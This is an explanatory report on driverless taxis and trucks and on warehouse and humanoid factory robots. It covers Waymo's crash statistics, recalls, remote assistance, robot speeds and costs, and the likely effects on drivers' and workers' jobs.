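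Waymo also loses money, although its exact loss is not public. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses had an operating loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Low fares are not obviously the cause. In spring 2025 the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20, against roughly $16 with Uber and $14 with Lyft. Some passengers will pay extra not to have a driver, whereas many callers and fast-food customers say they would rather deal with a person.

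Tesla and Amazon-owned Zoox also carried passengers without drivers by July 2026, but far fewer, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (2026). Zoox opened in Las Vegas in September 2025 with a vehicle that has no steering wheel.

Waymo's closest rival in size is Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu. It gave 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week, somewhat fewer than Waymo averaged at the time. Another Chinese company, Pony.ai, had just under 1,000 cars in late 2025 and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026.

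### Are the cars safer than people?

Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026. It counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. For the human rate, it divides police-reported crashes by miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

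| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury (Waymo's figures) | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo's figures) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Serious enough to report to the police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The figure for serious injuries is uncertain because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. The true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

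The IIHS did its own analysis for 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million miles. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept the 64 driverless crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This takes some judgement, but the researchers had no stake in Waymo. They found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

The two analyses disagree most about Austin. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, while the IIHS found a 4% higher rate of police-reportable crashes, though on a small sample. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, and the IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable ones. The analyses count different crashes over different periods, but part of the gap may come from Waymo's weighting, which raises the human crash rate used for comparison if its cars spend their time on the busiest streets.

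Critics quoted by Infobae object that Waymo's new, sensor-filled cars are being compared with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show that automatic braking works. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this objection. It compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of people driving the newest cars, and Waymo still had about 90% fewer injury claims.

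The most important comparison for replacement is between the crash rates of driverless taxis and human taxi drivers, and nobody has published a good one. Waymo says there are no public data on taxi drivers' crashes and miles. The crash rates of Waymo's American rivals are also unknown, because companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its miles voluntarily.

The figures include crashes in which someone else hit the Waymo, so they don't measure fault. In 2025, Understanding AI examined 45 serious crashes that had happened over several months. The one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

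### One in a million miles

Most driving is routine, and a system can learn it in a few years. The difficulty is the very large number of rare situations, which engineers call the long tail. Examples include a mattress falling off a truck and a police officer waving traffic the wrong way down a one-way street. The Cruise accident, in which another car threw a pedestrian under the robotaxi, was another.

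If a dangerous situation arises once in a million miles on average, the chance of not meeting it in N million miles is e^(−N). After one million miles, there is still a 37% chance that the cars have never met it, so a clean record is weak evidence that they can handle it. After three million miles, that chance falls to 5%.

Cars must also meet a situation many times before a company can show that they handle it reliably. Suppose the situation arises on average once per million miles and the cars mishandle a share q of these encounters. The chance of no failures over N million miles is then e^(−qN), which falls to 5% when N is about 3/q. To show with 95% confidence that its cars mishandle the situation at most one time in ten, a company therefore needs about 30 million miles without a failure.

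| What the clean record would show | Miles needed | Time at Waymo's pace in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The cars have met the situation | 3 million | 6 days |
| They mishandle it at most 1 time in 10 | 30 million | 8 weeks |
| At most 1 time in 100 | 300 million | 18 months |
| At most 1 time in 1,000 | 3 billion | 15 years |

Together, the six cars that finished DARPA's 2007 contest drove about 360 miles. Their chance of meeting this situation was under 0.04%, so the contest could not show how they would handle it. This is a large part of why a good demonstration in 2007 did not lead to a public service until 2020.

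If there are a thousand such situations, a car meets one about every thousand miles, but rarely the same one twice. Waymo estimates that a person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, so most drivers meet any given one at most once. People usually cope anyway, because they understand what a mattress is and what a police officer wants. Developers can recreate rare events in simulation and on test tracks instead of waiting for them on the road, but only events they have already met or thought of. Changing the software also makes the earlier driving record weaker evidence about the new version.

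Deaths are even rarer. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had around three over the distance Waymo has analysed, and probably fewer on city streets alone. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

### Recalls and investigations

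Some of Waymo's failures in 2026 happened in rare situations. On 20 April an empty car in San Antonio drove into a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, and the water swept it into a creek. The software slowed cars at standing water but did not always stop them. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, which meant updating their software, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). In June it recalled nearly 3,900 because some had driven past closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

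Errors around school buses are harder to excuse, because the buses stop on American streets every school day. Drivers must stop for a bus with its red lights flashing. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars, including one in which the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had corrected the software by mid-November 2025 and filed a recall the next month. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has also been investigating a crash in January in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

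The cars in a driverless fleet run the same software, so they all make the same mistakes. If one human taxi driver fails to stop for school buses, the others still stop. However, a company can also change how its whole fleet drives much faster than it could retrain people. Waymo was able to restrict its cars near flooded roads on the day of the San Antonio accident, while nobody can retrain thousands of taxi drivers in a day.

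### The people behind the cars

When a Waymo's software can't resolve a situation, the car stops and sends a question to a remote worker, who answers it or suggests a route while the car does the driving. Hubbard counts 161,824 of these stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, over 33.3 million miles. That is about four per 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. In 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Cruise's staff had to help its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. The two figures probably count different things, but the difference is very large.

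A rough calculation shows how much work is left for people. Waymo gave about 310,000 rides a week in California that quarter. If a human driver completes two rides an hour, those rides would take 155,000 hours of work a week, or about 3,900 full-time jobs. If each remote stop takes five minutes, the stops would take about 1,000 hours a week, or 26 jobs.

People also clean, charge and rescue the cars. If one such worker is on duty day and night for every ten of the roughly 2,100 cars in California, that adds about 880 jobs. Waymo would then need about one worker for every four drivers it doesn't need. The five minutes and the one worker per ten cars are both assumptions, and the second affects the result far more.

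The average also doesn't reflect the worst days, so a company that sizes its staff for an average day will be short of people in an emergency. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos requested confirmation at dark junctions at the same time. The remote staff could not keep up, and stalled cars blocked the streets.

### Trucks

Driverless trucks are several years behind taxis. Aurora began commercial runs without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although the observer did not drive. By October 2025 its trucks had covered 100,000 driverless miles, compared with the nearly 200 billion miles that American tractor-trailers drive each year. It had also opened a second route, of about 600 miles, from Fort Worth to El Paso. Waymo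 stopped its own truck programme in 2023 to concentrate on taxis.

Freeways don't have the pedestrians and junctions that make city driving hard, but a loaded truck needs much longer to stop than a car, and it can't pull over just anywhere when its software can't tell what to do. Besides driving, truckers inspect the vehicle, check the load, deal with warehouses and, under federal rules, set out warning triangles after a breakdown.

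Most companies therefore plan to automate only the freeway part of a trip and have people drive at each end. Mohan and Vaishnav (2022) estimated that this approach could affect up to 94% of US long-haul truckers' hours if the trucks could run everywhere in all weather, but only about 10% if they stayed in the sunny southern states. Aurora's first two routes are in Texas.

The United States has about 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers, and government statisticians expect that number to grow by 4% between 2024 and 2034. There are too few driverless trucks on the road to have affected employment or pay.

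### What has happened to drivers

Ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix are the most exposed so far. Their earnings also depend on how many other people are driving, what Uber and Lyft take from each fare, and the season, so a fall in pay after Waymo arrives is weak evidence by itself that Waymo caused it.

Waymo's size limits how much work it can take from drivers. California has about 800,000 ride-hailing drivers, most of them part-time. The 155,000 hours of work that Waymo does each week would come to about 12 minutes per driver if spread evenly. The true loss is smaller, since some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or driven themselves. It is also uneven, so a full-time driver in central San Francisco, where Waymo has been busy for years, could lose a lot of work while a driver in Fresno loses none.

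Pay may fall before the number of drivers does. When Uber spread across American cities, Berger, Chen and Frey (2018) found that taxi drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10%, but the number of taxi drivers did not fall. Robotaxis may have a similar effect on ride-hailing drivers, who choose their own hours and may keep driving but wait longer between passengers and earn less. In Wuhan, where Baidu runs one of its largest fleets, a taxi company publicly asked the city in 2024 to limit the robotaxis because its drivers were losing income.

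According to reports in October 2026, Waymo planned to increase its fleet to 20,000 cars. If those cars were as busy as today's, they would do the work of about 31,000 full-time drivers, enough to be noticeable in the cities where they operate. Some large US cities have been reluctant to allow the service, partly because officials worry about the loss of driving jobs, so local politics may slow its expansion as much as the limits of the technology do.

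### Forecasters and sceptics

Ford, Zimmer and Musk were wrong about the date, and by the end of 2022 Ford and Lyft had closed or sold the units developing their driverless cars. They were more accurate about the technology, since driverless cars now carry paying passengers at scale. Frey and Osborne gave taxi drivers an 89% chance of automation by 2033 and heavy-truck drivers 79%, so it is too early to judge their estimate.

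Some sceptics underestimated the technology itself. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task computers would struggle with, because it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that a driver follows. A year later, five vehicles finished the desert course. Engineers never had to write out all those rules, because much of a self-driving system learns from examples. In October 2022, the month Argo closed, *Bloomberg Businessweek* ran the headline "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". By then Waymo had been selling driverless rides in Phoenix for two years, and it now provides more than half a million a week.

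Sceptics who said cars that can drive anywhere were a long way off have been right so far. Waymo's cars still work only in areas the company has prepared, and it took about two decades and a lot of money to get from a desert race to operating in 15 cities.

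## Robots in factories and warehouses

A warehouse owner can prepare a building for robots far more thoroughly than Waymo can prepare a city. The floor is flat, the lights stay on and nearly everyone inside is an employee. Machines that each do one kind of task have therefore been common in warehouses and factories for years. Makers of humanoid robots want them to do many different tasks, but most of these robots are still being tested.

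GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, expected to deploy around 20,000 robots in 2026. But after 45 trials of humanoid robots, its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said in August that they had not yet brought a return on investment and were probably "a couple of years away" from it, according to FreightWaves' *North America becomes GXO’s fastest-growing market in Q2, topping $782M*.

### Amazon's million robots

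Amazon has more than a million robots, more than any other organisation, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). It got its first robots by buying Kiva Systems in 2012, whose wheeled robots carry whole shelves to workers so that nobody has to walk the aisles. Among the newer machines, Robin lifts single parcels out of a jumbled pile with suction cups, Cardinal packs parcels of up to 50 pounds into carts, and Sparrow recognises individual products and refills half-empty bins. Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch, works at only two sites, and Amazon doesn't plan to use it more widely until 2027.

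Companies stop using some robots within months of announcing them. In October 2025, Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, on its website (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*). By February 2026, according to a note at the top of the same page, Amazon no longer used Blue Jay, though the underlying technology would still be used elsewhere.

About 1.2 million people work in Amazon's warehouses, according to GeekWire. In October 2025 the *New York Times* published internal Amazon documents about its future hiring needs. The robotics team aimed to automate about 75% of operations by around 2033 and to avoid more than 600,000 US hires, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). By 2027 it expected to avoid about 160,000 hires and save $12.6 billion, or 30 cents an item. These were people Amazon would otherwise have hired as it grew,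 not current employees, so the headline of Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025) is misleading.

The savings seem to come almost entirely from wages. If the number of avoided jobs rises evenly from zero at the start of 2025 to 160,000 at the end of 2027, the total is 240,000 years of work. Savings of $12.6 billion would then be about $52,500 per year of work, which is not far below the full annual cost of a warehouse worker.

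Amazon replied that the documents showed one team's ideas, not the company's hiring plans, according to Business News This Week's *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era*. Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics told Fortune (2025) that a warehouse with more robots would need at least as many people, because it would process more orders and so produce more errors for people to fix. His claim could be consistent with the documents, since each warehouse might keep its thousand workers while Amazon needs fewer warehouses, or fewer people per parcel, than it would have without robots. In October 2026, Amazon announced its biggest-ever Christmas hiring (Hale, 2026, *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers*). But these jobs are seasonal, and growth can hide work lost to machines, as with bank tellers.

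The evidence on older factory robots is better. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared US areas whose industries adopted industrial robots quickly between 1990 and 2007 with areas where adoption was slower. They estimated that each robot reduced US employment by about three jobs.

Robots also change the jobs that remain. According to Business News This Week, a 2025 study of Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2019 found 40% fewer severe injuries at sites with robots but 77% more minor ones, possibly because people had to work faster.

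### What humanoids have done at work

The US start-up Figure put its Figure 02 robot to work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. Its only task was to take metal sheets from racks and set them on a fixture, where ordinary welding robots took over. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, it loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds.

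The robot averaged 56% of Figure's target rate, which was three parts every 84 seconds, or about 129 an hour. It may have been slow, or it may have been waiting for the line. The 90,000 parts work out to three for each of the 30,000 cars, or one car every two and a half minutes, and the welders may not have needed parts any faster.

Figure also aimed for more than 99% correct placement and no human interventions in a shift, but it doesn't say whether the robot met either target or how fast people do the job. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that there were two robots. One robot working ten-hour weekday shifts would take about six months to reach 1,250 hours, so the other was probably a spare. The forearm failed most often, and Figure redesigned it for the next model.

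BMW's own account, Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, calls the project a success but gives no speed or error rate either. The successor robot, Figure 03, now sorts parts into trolleys at the same plant. Ulrich Wieland, the plant's logistics chief, said in August that the robots are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

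At the Chinese bearing maker ZhaoFeng, 15 Kuavo robots from Leju Robotics load parts into machines. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, by an industry analyst rather than the companies, reports that a robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per load, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. The robots work at about 40% of a skilled worker's pace and succeed more than 98% of the time.

In a year, the robots made over 60,000 parts in around 1,000 hours. Those hours must be the combined total for all fifteen robots, because otherwise each would have loaded only four parts an hour. If so, each robot ran for about 67 hours that year. A skilled worker who kept loading a part every 15 seconds could have done all 60,000 in 250 hours, or about six weeks.

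A robot that attempts 60 loads an hour and succeeds 98% of the time fails 1.2 times an hour, so somebody may have to help it about every 50 minutes. One person could look after all fifteen robots, which would fail 18 times an hour in total. If each failure took two minutes to fix, that person would spend 36 minutes of every hour fixing failures. The fifteen robots would load about 900 parts an hour, as many as about four skilled workers at full pace. But a robot that drops a part may pick it up again without help, and the article gives no figure for how often people step in.

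Digit, a two-legged robot from the US company Agility Robotics, moves totes (plastic storage boxes) at a GXO warehouse in Georgia. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) announces the total but doesn't give the number of robots, their speed, their errors or how often people helped. *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, puts accuracy at about 98% and calculates that 100,000 totes over about 17 months is roughly 196 a day, which one person could move in a shift.

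Agility's accounts are more revealing, because it had to publish them before its stock-market listing in November. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and three Digit robots at its flagship customer. At Agility's list rent of $8,500 a month, renting out three robots would bring in $153,000 in six months. The company says Digits have logged 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, but very few of the robots can be earning full rent.

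Other robots have come much closer to human speed. In May 2026 Figure ran a ten-hour contest at a parcel conveyor, where a robot and a person had to place each parcel barcode down. The robot handled 12,732 parcels and the person, who took breaks for lunch and the toilet, handled 12,924, according to *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The paper's reporter watched the broadcast for five minutes and saw the robot place two parcels wrongly, out of about 106 if it was working at its average speed. That is a tiny sample, but it fits the 98% at other sites.

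The same article reports that the Chinese robot G2 made 64,828 moves on an electronics line during a 64-hour broadcast, with a 99.99% success rate, or about six errors. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that a G2 on a line for seat-belt parts took as little as 12.9 seconds to do a job that took a worker about 18.

| Robot and task | Robot's pace | Person's pace | Success |
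|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, loading metal sheets | 72 an hour | Not published | Not published |
| Kuavo, loading bearing parts | 35–40 seconds | 15 seconds | Above 98% |
| Digit, moving totes | About 196 a day for the site | Not published | About 98% |
| Figure, placing parcels | 1,273 an hour | 1,292 an hour | Not published |
| G2, electronics line | About 1,000 an hour | Not published | 99.99% |
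| G2, seat-belt parts | 12.9 seconds at best | About 18 seconds | Not published |

The makers chose the tasks in the last three rows, and two of the three were broadcasts. According to Vedomosti, staff at a robot training centre in Liuzhou told Reuters in August that robots sorted boxes and packed food at about 20% of human speed. Both reports can be true, because a robot can be fast at a task its maker has tuned for months and slow at another.

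### What a load costs

At its October investor day, Agility compared Digit's rent with the cost of an American worker, $30.50 an hour including benefits. If Digit works 20 hours a day all year, its rent comes to about $14 an hour, less than half as much. But the comparison holds only if the robot does as much in an hour as the worker.

Customers can also buy a Digit. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, gives the price as about $200,000, plus $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over its five-year life, that is $400,000, or $80,000 a year. The cost of one load is

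(yearly cost ÷ hours worked per year) ÷ loads per hour

The table applies Digit's price to a robot that, like Kuavo, does 60 loads an hour. Kuavo's price may well be lower. At $30.50 an hour and 15 seconds a load, a person costs about 13 cents a load.

| Hours worked per year | Robot's cost per hour | Cost per load | Pace needed to match the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $40 | 67 cents | 131% of human pace |
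| 4,000 (two shifts) | $20 | 33 cents | 66% |
| 7,300 (20 hours a day) | $11 | 18 cents | 36% |

The last column is the robot's hourly cost divided by the worker's. A robot at 40% of human pace is cheaper than a worker who costs $30.50 an hour only if it runs almost around the clock and almost never waits for the machine it feeds. 钛媒体 roughly estimates that a Digit now works 720 to 2,400 hours a year, so the top row is the most realistic. Repairs matter less, because at 1.2 failures an hour and two minutes each, a helper who costs $30.50 an hour adds about 2 cents a load. In China, where wages are far lower, the robot would also have to be much cheaper.

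The main competitor to a humanoid robot is often a simpler machine. A fixed robotic arm can load a part in as little as 10 seconds, according to City News Service, which argues that humanoids suit smaller factories that keep changing what they make. Ben Armstrong of MIT called humanoids a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs.

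### Why the factory floor is hard

Moravec's paradox is easy to see in a clothing factory. People can separate two pieces of fabric without thinking, but a robot that grips too hard distorts the cloth and one that grips too softly drops it. Lou Lingtong, who runs the Chinese company Aitu, compares it to picking up tofu. His robots separate the pieces 97% of the time, but that figure covers only one type of fabric and one product. Rigid parts can also be difficult to grip. Kuavo needed about 15,000 practice grasps before it could hold ZhaoFeng's steel rings steadily.

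Robots also do worse when their surroundings change. Engineers can get success rates above 95% in a laboratory, but a factory has oil stains, changing light and people walking past. According to City News Service, training in simulation brings a robot to a score of 30 to 60, practice at a training centre raises it to around 80, and only data from the production line gets it above 98%. Reuters describes a robot that had learned a job at one workstation but could not do it at the next, where the equipment, the position of the parts and the light were slightly different. A person who has learned the job at one station can usually do it at the next within minutes. If every new station needs weeks of tuning, a robot meant for many tasks is much less useful.

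Most humanoid robots run for two to four hours on a charge, according to a McKinsey estimate that Vedomosti cites. Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* states that Digit 5, due in 2027, will run for 90 minutes and recharge in nine minutes, so it could work more than 20 hours a day.

Making robots safe to work beside people may take longer. A wheeled robot can stop when someone steps in front of it, but a two-legged one has to keep balancing and may fall on them if it loses power. Agility Robotics calls Digit 5 its first humanoid designed to work close to people without physical barriers. It will detect people and move away, stop or sit down when they come close. A humanoid that needed a fence would lose much of the benefit of fitting into a building designed for people.

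### Robots with a person behind them

Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots mingled with guests and served drinks at an event near Los Angeles on 10 October 2024. Elon Musk told the crowd that the robots would walk among them, but did not mention that staff were remotely controlling much of what the robots did. When a guest asked one of the robots about this, the voice from it acknowledged that a human was assisting. Bloomberg reported the remote control within days.

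1X's home robot, NEO, went on sale for $20,000 in October 2025. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried it beforehand, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. Fetching a bottle of water from the fridge took just over a minute, and putting three things in the dishwasher took about five. 1X was open about this, and planned to let buyers book a remote employee for chores that NEO couldn't do alone.

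A teleoperated demonstration still shows what a robot's hardware can do. If a person can pour a drink by controlling Optimus remotely, its hands and arms are good enough for pouring drinks. But the demonstration doesn't show whether the robot can decide for itself what to do, as it would have to in order to replace the person. Developers also use teleoperation for training. Agility, for example, records people guiding Digit through a task and uses the recordings to teach it new skills.

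Teleoperation could also move jobs without automating them, as offshoring does for call centres. Suppose a robot costs $20 an hour and a remote operator in a low-wage country costs $5. Together they would have to work at 82% of the pace of an on-site worker who costs $30.50 an hour to break even. NEO's five minutes at the dishwasher suggest that teleoperated robots are far below that pace. The operator cost per robot would fall if one person could watch ten robots and step in only when one got stuck, but the robots would then be doing most of the work autonomously.

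### The case for fast change

Prices may fall quickly. Agility expects the parts for a Digit 5 to cost $150,000 at first, more than the $125,000 for today's model, then $75,000 if it makes 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 if it makes 10,000. If the purchase price fell from $200,000 to $60,000 and the other charges stayed the same, a robot on two shifts would cost $13 an hour. It would then need to work at only 43% of human pace to match a worker who costs $30.50 an hour, and Kuavo nearly reaches that pace. But Agility wants investors, and its forecasts depend on selling thousands of robots before the price falls.

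Reliability is improving too. If the G2's 99.99% success rate held in ordinary work, fifteen robots each handling 60 loads an hour would together fail about once in eleven hours, instead of 18 times an hour. Aitu estimates that its fabric robot, which is still in production trials, would pay for itself in about 18 months. Lou says that far more garment workers leave the industry each year than robots replace, so factories have vacancies.

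Analysts expect Chinese companies to ship 62,500 humanoids in 2026, up from about 18,000 in 2025. But shipments are a poor measure of how many robots are working. The founder of the robotics company LinkerBot estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 and that only a few thousand of them are doing jobs, according to Nexithon Technologies. Customers bought most of the others for entertainment.

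In November GXO and Apptronik, a Texas robot maker, announced a plan to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years. Trials will start in 2027, and the roll-out depends on Apollo meeting agreed targets for productivity and safety, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). GXO has also agreed to use Agility's Digit at two more warehouses from early 2027, but KultureGeek's *Digit : le robot humanoïde va travailler dans deux nouveaux entrepôts GXO* reports that Agility has not said how many robots will go there or how much work they should do.

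Agility's $300 million order for about 1,000 Digit robots comes from a single unnamed customer with ties to the company. The customer receives rights to buy Agility shares as the robots arrive, and each batch depends on Digit learning a further task at an agreed speed. Amazon, which invested in Agility in 2022 and tested Digit in its own warehouses, was no longer an active commercial customer by June 2026, according to press reports that 钛媒体 cites.

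Even if these plans succeed, the early effect on jobs will be small. A robot that works two shifts at 40% of human pace does the work of 0.8 full-time workers, so GXO's 1,000 Apollos would replace about 800 people in a workforce of more than 150,000. China could change faster. If shipments kept growing at this year's rate, they would reach about 2.6 million robots in 2029. If all of those robots worked at the same pace, they would do the jobs of about two million people, in a country with more than 100 million manufacturing workers.
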